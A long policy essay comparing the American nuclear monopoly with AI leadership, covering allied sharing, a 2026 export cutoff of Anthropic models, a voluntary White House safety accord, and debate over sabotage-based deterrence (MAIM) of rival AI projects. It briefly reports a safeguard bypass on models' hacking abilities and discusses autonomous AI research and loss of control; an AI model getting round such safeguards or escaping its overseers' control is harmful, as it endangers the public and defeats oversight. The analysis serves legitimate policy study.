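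The record does not support using the bargain as a precedent for Aschenbrenner's offer to China itself. The NPT did not require the Soviet Union to give up any weapons, and Eisenhower's proposed bank, to which it would have contributed a little fissile material, was never set up. When Moscow did accept limits on its own arsenal, from the 1970s onwards, the two sides were roughly equal. While the United States alone had the bomb, it made the Soviet Union only one major offer to give it up, the Baruch Plan.

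## Who holds the lead among allies, governments and companies

Aschenbrenner and Amodei imagine a coalition of democracies holding the lead in AI. A coalition also built the atomic bomb, with British and Canadian scientists working alongside Americans. But the United States held the monopoly alone, because Congress outlawed most sharing with allies within a year of Hiroshima.

### From Quebec to the British bomb

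Britain was ahead at first. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the scarce form of uranium that splits most readily. When President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort in October 1941, the British government thought it had little to gain and did not pursue the proposal.

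Nine months later Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Prime Minister Winston Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was a "dwindling asset". The Americans were overtaking it, and Anderson wanted a merger while Britain still had something to contribute. By then the Americans needed a merger less, and in January 1943 they stopped sharing most of their results.

Churchill lobbied Roosevelt for months, and on 19 August 1943 they signed a secret agreement at Quebec. Its main terms were:

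- The two countries would pool their work on the bomb.
- Neither would ever use it against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else, or pass information to anyone else, without the other's consent.
- The American president would decide what industrial and commercial use Britain could make of atomic energy after the war.

The Quebec Agreement worked until the war ended. British scientists joined the American laboratories, and in July 1945 Britain formally consented to the use of the bomb on Japan, so its right to refuse was never tested.

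Roosevelt and Churchill had also agreed, in September 1944, that full collaboration would continue after the war until both countries chose to end it. After Roosevelt died, American officials couldn't find their copy of the agreement, which someone had misfiled among naval papers. In November 1945 Truman signed a new promise of "full and effective cooperation". The following April he told Churchill's successor, Clement Attlee, that the promise did not oblige the United States to help Britain build atomic plants.

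The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, restricted information about making bombs and bomb material, with no exception for allies. Passing on this information with intent to harm the United States carried penalties up to death. Most of the legislators who voted for the Act had never heard of the Quebec Agreement. Its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, is said to have told Churchill years later that there would have been no such Act if Congress had seen the agreement.

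On 8 January 1947 Attlee and a few senior ministers secretly decided that Britain would build its own bomb. They feared that the United States would return to isolationism and that Britain would stop being a great power.

Britain still had its right of consent, and congressional leaders were appalled when they learned of it that spring. Britain also had a claim on uranium from the Belgian Congo, which the American programme badly needed. In January 1948 it gave up its right of consent and its share of two years' Congo ore in return for a limited exchange of technical information. Six months later it let American bombers move onto its airfields. When Truman remarked in November 1950 that he was considering the bomb for Korea, Attlee flew to Washington to ask for a promise of consultation. The published statement recorded only that Truman wished to keep Attlee informed.

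Britain tested its first bomb on 3 October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. The United States tested a hydrogen device a month later, so Britain was behind again. Full cooperation between Britain and the United States returned in the summer of 1958, twelve years after the McMahon Act ended it. By then Sputnik, the first satellite, had shaken American confidence, and Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb.

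### What an ally can hold on to

Aschenbrenner cites the Quebec Agreement as evidence that allies can pool their work on a weapon. Britain's experience suggests that the leading state can also end the sharing once it is ahead. By the time the United States did so, Britain had already handed over its best ideas. Britain regained full access only after showing that it could build nuclear weapons without American help.

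Bad faith explains only part of this. The Quebec Agreement was a secret promise between two leaders, which Congress had never approved and knew nothing about. A published treaty, approved by the Senate, would have been much harder to disregard, though the United States could still have withdrawn from it.

America's allies today have more leverage than Britain did. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. The United States needs these supplies every year, whereas it needed Frisch and Peierls's calculation only once. Britain's most similar asset was Congo uranium, which it sold cheaply while it depended on American economic aid. The allies could lose leverage in the same way if the United States moves more chip-making home, or if American AI learns to design substitutes for what they supply.

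### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to switch off both models worldwide. The order tested how the United States treats its allies when it worries about a powerful technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says officials acted after a US company told them that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited in the letter the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

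Anthropic considered the order disproportionate. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the technique had found only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a process set out in law.

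The legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown points out that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled export, and had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department that power. Only ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an AI order that explicitly barred mandatory licensing (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). Published American policy would not have led an ally to expect the letter.

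Like the Act of 1946, the order treated allies and adversaries alike. Britain asked for an exemption, and an anonymous source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that American officials expected any relaxation to apply globally. The European Union had to negotiate for access with the White House rather than with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

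Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reported politicians' reactions. French President Emmanuel Macron called the ban "strictly nationalist". Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be making a mistake not to diversify. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, wanted France to treat AI as part of its sovereignty, as it had treated nuclear power, reasoning much as Attlee's ministers had in 1947.

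Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, letting "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approved users were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement.

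Eighteen days is a short interruption compared with twelve years, and the government seems to have been reacting to a security scare rather than trying to keep AI from its allies. But the allies of 2026 were in a weaker position than Britain in 1946, because a customer who loses access to a model on American servers keeps nothing. Britain's scientists came home knowing a great deal about how to build a bomb, and the country still took almost six years to go from deciding to build one to testing it.

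Access has remained uncertain since. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released its Mythos 5.1 model without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested the company's earlier models. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that American organisations did get early access. British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism. But Anthropic had given no reason, and OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra a week earlier, so this may have been one company's decision about one model. Britain would have had no right to object in either case.

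### A state's bomb and a company's product

The US government owned the bomb from the start. Companies built the plants under contract. DuPont, for example, built the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. On 1 January 1947 the army handed the programme to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of all bomb material and of the plants that produced it in quantity.

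Frontier AI belongs to several competing companies that need to sell it. The valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers around the world adopting their most advanced models, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). The lead that strategies attribute to America or the West is therefore held by firms that are trying to spread the technology.

Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, and that analysts have neglected three parts of the comparison: the Manhattan Project framing, safety, and command and control. Only the president can order an American nuclear launch. The heads of AI companies also decide alone to release models that could eventually harm millions of people, but the harm comes later, when other people misuse them. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Gibbons finds the comparison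 useful as a warning against giving so much responsibility to one person. Members of Congress have tried to limit the president's authority to launch first, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree to a launch.

Gibbons concludes from all three parts that the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A new Manhattan Project fits badly with that conclusion, because it would aim to reach advanced AI sooner. The June order qualifies the point about company heads, since a cabinet secretary reversed a release within days, though only after the models had gone on sale.

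### Whether the government should run one project

Supporters of a government project want to return the lead to government control, as the Commission's proposal to Congress would. Aschenbrenner thinks it is reckless to let private companies control a decisive weapon, and expects that only a government could protect the work from foreign spies.

Another argument for merging the American projects is computing power. By Epoch AI's count of May 2025, the United States had about five times China's capacity in large clusters. If five American companies split that capacity equally, a national Chinese project using all of China's capacity would be level with each of them. A merged American project would keep the fivefold advantage and the lead of about 14 months that goes with it.

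The strongest argument for a merger seems to be that it would make pausing easier. Aschenbrenner's six-month safety pause depends on a lead over China, but a company's nearest competitor is usually another American company. A company only two months ahead of that competitor would lose its lead during the pause, even if China were two years behind. A single project would have no domestic competitor to overtake it.

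Opponents doubt that getting ahead makes anyone safer. An opinion article in Common Dreams recalls that the atomic scientists justified their work by the danger of a German bomb. That danger had largely passed by the time the project was well under way, and wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent. A secret AI project could silence its doubters in the same way. It would also shut out most independent evaluators and put one government in charge of the most powerful technology in the country. Katzke and Futerman's fear that victory could destroy democracy at home applies most strongly to such a project.

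A project run under military secrecy would also have trouble employing foreigners. Fermi, Szilard and Bethe were all immigrants, and the wartime programme could hardly have done without people like them. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees until a second letter exempted them. A government project would face that problem every day, and it would probably exclude allies from the beginning.

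Much of what supporters of a merger want doesn't require one. A law that made every American company stop at the same point would allow a pause just as well, and legal security standards could protect models wherever they are. Pooled computing power is the main thing that regulation can't supply, and it is mostly useful for developing AI faster.

Washington has meanwhile tried to control the companies without owning them. In March 2026, Anthropic sued the Defense Department for calling it a "supply chain risk". Two legal scholars quoted in the International Bar Association's *Tech and the special relationship* saw the Pentagon's pressure as closer to "the beginning of a partial nationalisation of the AI industry". In June, a directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, and OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly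 at the government's request. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls this a shift towards "ad hoc government control". Such control gives officials real power over particular companies, but it is too unpredictable to be the basis of a plan for a two-year lead.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence took the opposite approach. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

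1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The government got a public promise but no new legal power. None of the four layers lets officials inspect a model or stop its release, and the reports go to the company's own board. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start". The text still leaves room to turn the measures into law later.

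In December the six companies agreed to deadlines of 31 December for forming their internal teams and hiring their auditors, and 31 January 2027 for putting minimum standards in place. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The government's task force, under the director of national intelligence, may also let the industry set up its own standards body, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

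| | Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the technology | The government | The companies |
| Who checks it | A government commission | Company teams, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Who may share it abroad | Almost nobody | Not covered |
| Penalty for a breach | Prison, or death in the gravest cases | None in law |

The accord could still make AI safer, especially if the auditors are good and publish what they find. But it does very little to combine six companies' separate leads into one that a president could use in negotiations.

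### What public sale does to the lessons of the monopoly

AI Frontiers notes that companies need to make their models widely available to be profitable, but selling a model exposes it to imitation. Groves, by contrast, never had to fund Los Alamos through sales.

Selling AI publicly also changes how a leader can put pressure on others. Rivals can try a commercial model, so the leader has less trouble proving what its AI can do, at least up to the level it is willing to sell. The leader can also threaten to withdraw the product, but that threat works only on customers. In June the United States demonstrated its power over Britain, France and Canada, but China, its main rival, lost almost nothing because Anthropic did not offer its models there.

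Private ownership of AI gives a rival another reason to doubt an offer like the Baruch Plan. Truman could offer to give up every American bomb because the government owned them all. A president who offered China a slowdown today would need either the companies' consent or a new law, since the accord provides no way to compel them and export controls restrict foreign access, not training at home. Suppose Chinese officials think it 80 percent likely that the president is sincere and, if so, 70 percent likely that the companies will comply. They would then see a 56 percent chance that the offer will be honored. In the earlier illustration, a rival with a 30 percent chance of catching up needed 63 percent to accept, so it would refuse this offer, but it would accept the same offer at 80 percent from a government with full control.

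The nonproliferation bargain is the one case where commercial AI might work better than reactors did, because a supplier that can cut off every user in an evening could enforce almost any condition on peaceful use. But the bargain is harder to strike now that customers have seen such a cutoff happen.

Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the embargo's effect to that of Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary at the time of the leaks, recalls that foreign distrust of American technology companies outlasted the reforms that followed. By his count, some 46 countries are already putting public money into about 135 AI projects of their own. Few of these projects are likely to match the American companies soon, but a country can refuse a coalition's terms if it has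 a good enough model that Washington can't switch off, and it can already download several from China.

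## How deterrence by threat of sabotage is meant to work

Aschenbrenner's plan and the entente both depend on China tolerating an American lead for months or years while the leader makes its AI safe and negotiates. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think China would not. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they call the plan to win the AI race the "monopoly strategy" and give two reasons why a rival would try to stop it. First, a rival that expects the winner to dictate terms gains nothing by waiting. Second, the rival would also suffer if the leader lost control of its AI, so it has to worry about the leader's competence as well as its intentions.

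The second reason applies even to a leader that everyone trusts. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that allies would also have grounds for alarm if one state let AI systems design their own successors. Better promises from Washington might reassure Britain or Japan about American motives, but they wouldn't make the AI easier to control.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn this hostility into a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Their strategy also involves competing economically and militarily and keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, but it depends mainly on MAIM to stop any state from seizing a decisive advantage.

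### The argument in four premises

1. Rivals can see a bid for AI dominance while it is under way.
2. They can disable it.
3. They would rather disable it, and risk a conflict, than let it succeed.
4. Every government involved knows all this.

If the premises hold, a government has little reason to start such a project, because it expects to lose the project to sabotage and perhaps face a war as well. In the best case, the threat alone is enough to deter governments, and no sabotage takes place.

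Only some AI development counts as a bid for dominance. The main example is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without human help. A country that started one could turn a lead of a few months into a very large gap in capability. If the gap stayed small, rivals would have much less reason to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja offer evidence for the first two premises. Advanced AI needs hardware costing billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most AI companies have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by using time and money that it needs for the race. For the third premise, they point out that Russia would not rely on an American promise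 to use superintelligence peacefully.

Stalin had no comparable option in 1945. His spies could help him copy the American bomb, but he had no practical way to stop the United States from building more.

### The escalation ladder and the measures to steady it

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder. It starts with covert sabotage, continues through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities, and ends with wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Starting at the bottom gives the other side a chance to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether a milder response is enough, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt development well short of superintelligence.)

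Three measures are supposed to make the arrangement less dangerous:

- **Known thresholds.** Governments tell one another which projects they would consider intolerable and how they would respond, and they keep revising the list as the technology changes.
- **Remote data centres.** Companies build large AI facilities away from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and look less like the start of a general war.
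- **Inspection.** Governments let one another check what their data centres are doing, partly with the help of AI, so that nobody attacks because of a false alarm.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. This is probably the hardest part to accept politically, because an American president would have to explain to Congress why the country's most valuable technology should stay vulnerable to Chinese sabotage.

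### How MAIM differs from MAD

The name MAIM resembles that of mutual assured destruction (MAD), and much of the early criticism concerned the comparison between the two. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make nuclear deterrence reliable, including an unmistakable trigger, a known attacker and weapons that survive a first strike. They find that MAIM lacks four of these and that the other three are doubtful.

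Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War did not turn into direct war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but deny that it matters. They say they used MAD as a teaching aid and that the case for MAIM depends on features of AI.

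| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A rival's approach to superintelligence |
| The response | Retaliation afterwards | Sabotage beforehand |
| What stays vulnerable | Cities | AI projects |
| What a government must know | Who attacked | How close the rival is |
| Intended duration | Indefinite | Some years, until inspection can replace it |

This reply deals with some of the objections. A government that fears losing its AI project to sabotage is deterred even if it couldn't prove who the saboteur was, and the saboteur doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike. But it is much harder to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence than to detect missiles in the air.

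### Red lines

Wildeford and Delaney's first objection is that AI improves gradually. A government could reach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a line, the intelligence recursion, and that deterrence doesn't need a precise one. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never defined "enough", yet rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. Delaney gives a similar example in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever do so.

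These examples show that a vague line can deter, but each involves an act that everyone would recognise as hostile, whereas AI research is ordinary business. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown partly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors. That help falls short of the fully autonomous research that Hendrycks and Khoja describe, but a foreign government would have to judge by how much.

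A rival may also have little time to react. MIRI considers the start of a recursion about the last point at which a rival could act, since some people think the process could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that if it proves faster, the same inspection system could support earlier red lines.

MIRI would move the line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could see both more easily than research inside a company. But the leading AI companies already use large data centres full of advanced chips, so this line would rule out much of their present business, along with benefits unrelated to superintelligence.

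### Visibility

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that a government has to observe its rival's progress reliably before it can threaten to stop it. MIRI adds that even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and that a finished model can improve considerably once its makers give it better tools. A spy who learned everything the developers knew would therefore still be uncertain about what the model could do.

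Inspections would help, but MIRI finds the argument for them circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, yet a government needs inspections to see what rivals are doing, and it can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see. To get inspections accepted in the first place, it might have to threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, which looks more like blackmail than self-defence.

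Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary spying and add inspections later. Spying seems workable for China, if *America's Superintelligence Project* was right that Chinese intelligence has penetrated every leading American lab. Whether the United States can see as far into Chinese projects is less clear. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which considers a regime of threatened sabotage a possible default, says it would be stable only if each side had enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. If only China had both, the threat of sabotage would deter only the United States.

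Intelligence can also underestimate or overestimate a rival's progress. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union was almost four years further from a bomb than it was. A government that made the same mistake under MAIM would fail to act in time. In the late 1950s Americans feared a missile gap that didn't exist, and a mistake of that kind under MAIM could start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that suspicious governments might attack anyway. But MAIM would make such attacks accepted policy, so its supporters need to show that the added inspections and communication would prevent more mistaken attacks than this acceptance would cause.

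### Hidden and dispersed computing

A developer could make sabotage harder by splitting its training runs among many sites or building underground. Wildeford and Delaney think that either might eventually let a project continue in relative secrecy. In an early RAND commentary on MAIM, Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller questioned whether attacks could work even now. Mazarr again argues that, without nuclear weapons, neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland.

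Hendrycks and Khoja say that the largest projects are still concentrated and exposed, and that hiding them would slow them down. This is a good answer for the next few years, but it gets weaker as training gets cheaper. Amodei estimates that the cost falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $1 million in five years. If a model of that quality could start a recursion, many organisations could train one without attracting attention, though they would still need a lot of computing power to run thousands of copies.

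Better cybersecurity might not make the situation safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left. A government that wanted to stop a rival would then have no milder option to try first.

### Sabotage that only delays

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a determined country. Developers can restart from saved versions of their models, and they can rebuild or move damaged facilities. David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI analysis, reports that in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in these exercises, though he acknowledged that the sample was small.

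Rehman and his RAND colleagues found a related flaw in the threat. A country loses its AI project whether it gives in or is sabotaged, so it might as well try to complete the project.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the risk of a wider conflict adds to deterrence. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a country, a project costs 5, and holding back is worth 0. If sabotage would stop the project for good with probability *s*, trying is worth 100(1 − *s*) − 5, so the country should hold back only if sabotage is more than 95 percent likely to work. If any attempt also brings a wider conflict that does the country 50 worth of harm, trying is worth 100(1 − *s*) − 55, and the country should hold back if sabotage is more than 45 percent likely to work.

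Much of the deterrence therefore comes from the threat of damage beyond the project itself. MIRI similarly concludes that MAIM starts as deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, but would probably have to become deterrence by punishment, which threatens enough harm that even success would not be worth it. A wider conflict would also hurt the attacker, so its threat would be harder to believe.

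Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. A country that expects sabotage has to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research. It may also choose safer methods if rivals reserve their worst threats for an intelligence recursion. If it ignores every warning, other governments will learn that it intends to continue despite the threats.

Delay may also be more useful than MIRI allows, depending on who causes it. Chinese models have recently trailed American ones by about seven months. If China delayed the American projects by six months and continued at its own speed, the American lead would shrink to about one month. Russia, which is far behind, would gain much less from sabotage. But if the United States then delayed China equally, the lead would return to seven months, and the only lasting effect would be that both countries reached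 superintelligence later. People who want more time for safety research might welcome that, if the sabotage didn't grow into a war.

### Escalation to war

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem for MAIM's credibility is that a threat of sabotage may itself be deterrable. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. A physical attack would be even more dangerous because, as Delaney notes, the United States seems to have no way to know that one of China's longest-range missiles is not nuclear when it is incoming.

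Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American threat to show that vague red lines work. If they are right that it protects the American power grid, it might also protect American data centres by deterring China from sabotaging them. Their example therefore supports their view of red lines but somewhat weakens their view of sabotage.

Their main reply is that the danger comes from superintelligence. They argue that a state that loses hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's AI might prefer outright preventive war, while a series of smaller, escalating steps at least gives both sides time to negotiate. They also reject the RAND authors' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", which they think fits the attempt to dominate everyone else. They consider sabotage in response to be self-defence.

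According to the RAND paper, each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity because neither would know when the critical moment had come, and the likely result would be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The 1945–1949 crises are somewhat reassuring, since the United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting over Berlin. But neither had a policy of attacking the other's laboratories, and under MAIM a government that waited for clearer evidence might lose its chance to act.

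According to a separate RAND study, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, two beliefs could together lead a government's leaders to "roll the iron dice" of preventive war. The first is that AGI is about to put them permanently at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them. The second is that force could prevent this without causing a general war that might destroy them anyway. MAIM's supporters have concentrated on the first belief. Remote data centres and the lower steps of the ladder are meant to encourage the second, so the measures that make sabotage less likely to become a war could also make leaders readier to use force.

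### What games, models and officials indicate

Governments have not tested MAIM, so the evidence comes mainly from games and models. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported on a board game in which teams play governments and technology companies. Teams playing governments sometimes used military force to keep the leader from deploying transformative AI when they thought they were falling behind. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI in these games but did not stop it. Players face no real consequences, so they may take more risks than real leaders would.

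RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* presents a mathematical model of the competition between the United States and China. In the model, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but sabotage is each country's best choice whatever the other does, so both choose it. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Repeated play also makes it worse, although it helps players cooperate in many games.

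The model and MIRI's exercises support the MAIM argument's claim that rivals have strong reasons to interfere with each other. But in both, the sabotage continues, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope for a threat strong enough that nobody has to carry it out.

It is harder to tell what officials think. In early 2026 Mazarr saw no sign that either government expected a sudden, decisive defeat in AI. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, similarly finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the central goal it is in Silicon Valley. CNAS also argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which might not always work. If Chinese leaders agree, they have less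 reason to risk a war over American AI.

Washington's policy experts have begun to consider the American side of MAIM. The CNAS report recommends that officials rehearse when and how the United States might try to keep China from reaching AGI. Its author, Jacob Stokes, has said the options to assess include military strikes on Chinese data centres. Recommending that officials study such options is still far from making a threat that China would believe. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. That shows official concern, but deterrence would also require China to make clear how it would respond.

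Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments would come to treat a large training run as an act of war, given that AI training is currently legitimate and missile strikes on data centres are unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Data centres have since become targets in at least one war, with Iran bombing Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But Iran was already fighting, and neither country it hit has nuclear weapons.

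### A forecast or a recommendation

MAIM can be read as a forecast that states will behave this way or as a recommendation that they should. Wildeford and Delaney complained that *Superintelligence Strategy* blurred the two, and a defender who replied to them agreed that the paper could have been clearer. On the defender's account, the forecast is that AI projects are now exposed to sabotage and that rivals have reasons to exploit this. The recommendation is that states should keep the projects exposed even when technology makes it possible to protect them. MAIM's supporters are certainly doing more than forecasting, since the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, has urged policymakers to "put this strategy into action".

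In a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney split the forecast into three steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the previous ones had happened.

| Step | Delaney's estimate | Chance of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| China expects a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless | 70% | 70% |
| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
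| The United States backs down | 60% | 25% |

The final 25 percent is the chance that MAIM is correct as a forecast. On the same numbers, there is a 17 percent chance that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States refuses to back down. This would not always mean war, because the United States might continue in better-protected facilities, but the risk is still large. The estimates leave out cases in which the threat alone is enough and China never has to act.

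Commenters on Delaney's review disagreed with the estimates in both directions. One put the chance of low-level MAIM at about 60 percent, reasoning that China is already used to cyber operations and wants to keep up with the United States whether or not it believes in superintelligence. Another thought the elderly leaders of the Chinese Communist Party were unlikely to be confident enough about superintelligence to risk a war over it, especially with Chinese companies telling them they were only slightly behind.

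Someone who accepts the forecast that China will attack American AI projects could still reject the recommendation. One response to that prospect is to slow down and negotiate. Wildeford and Delaney describe another, in which the United States protects its projects, hides their progress and threatens massive retaliation. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination.

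According to Delaney, people who prefer MAIM should want remote data centres and less than the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and don't need missiles to stop it. People who prefer an American race should want hardened data centres and training spread across many sites. Aschenbrenner, who wants much better security, belongs in the second group. Both groups have reason to support research on verification and on controlling AI, since either could help whichever policy wins.

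Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, which creates a difficulty for MAIM. A company's security would have to stop a criminal group but still let in a Chinese intelligence agency. That may be possible, because states are much more capable than most criminals. But if the agency stole a model, keeping that copy from terrorists would depend on the agency's own security.

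### Resilience as an alternative

Two of MAIM's early critics at RAND have since proposed to make sabotage less useful. Under Mazarr's version, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also keep investing to avoid falling far behind, watch Chinese progress closely, and protect its AI industry and society from AI-related dangers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience and on ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down.

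Much of this is the opposite of what MAIM requires. Mazarr wants to disperse, hide and harden AI facilities, which Hendrycks and Khoja would treat as a possible escalation. The disagreement depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would change the balance of power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and thinks scientific validation and manufacturing will slow its effects. If he is right, no single breakthrough would let one country disarm another, and well-protected projects would calm both sides.

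If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about an intelligence recursion, a country could go from a modest lead to an overwhelming one before its rival's defences caught up. Hardened data centres would then protect the project that the rival most needed to stop, and a promise not to attack it would be very hard to keep. Mazarr's approach also does less to prevent a country from losing control of its own AI, since protecting a project from foreign sabotage doesn't make its AI safer.

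## The nuclear precedents cited for sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also support MAIM with nuclear history. They cite Bertrand Russell's proposals about the Soviet Union, an American study of a strike on China, and the Stuxnet attack on Iran as evidence that states may act against a dangerous rival. Their examples of how rivals can keep such a standoff calm are the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty, and the placing of missile silos far from cities.

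### Russell's ultimatum

Hendrycks and colleagues write that Russell, a philosopher and usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise. His public proposal was closer to an ultimatum. While the West alone had the bomb, he wanted it to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy.

Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, the article that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, distinguishes three positions:

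- The West should attack, whatever the Soviet Union does.
- The West should attack unless the Soviet Union gives in to a threat of war, and it probably will give in.
- The West should attack unless the Soviet Union gives in to a threat of war, and it probably won't give in.

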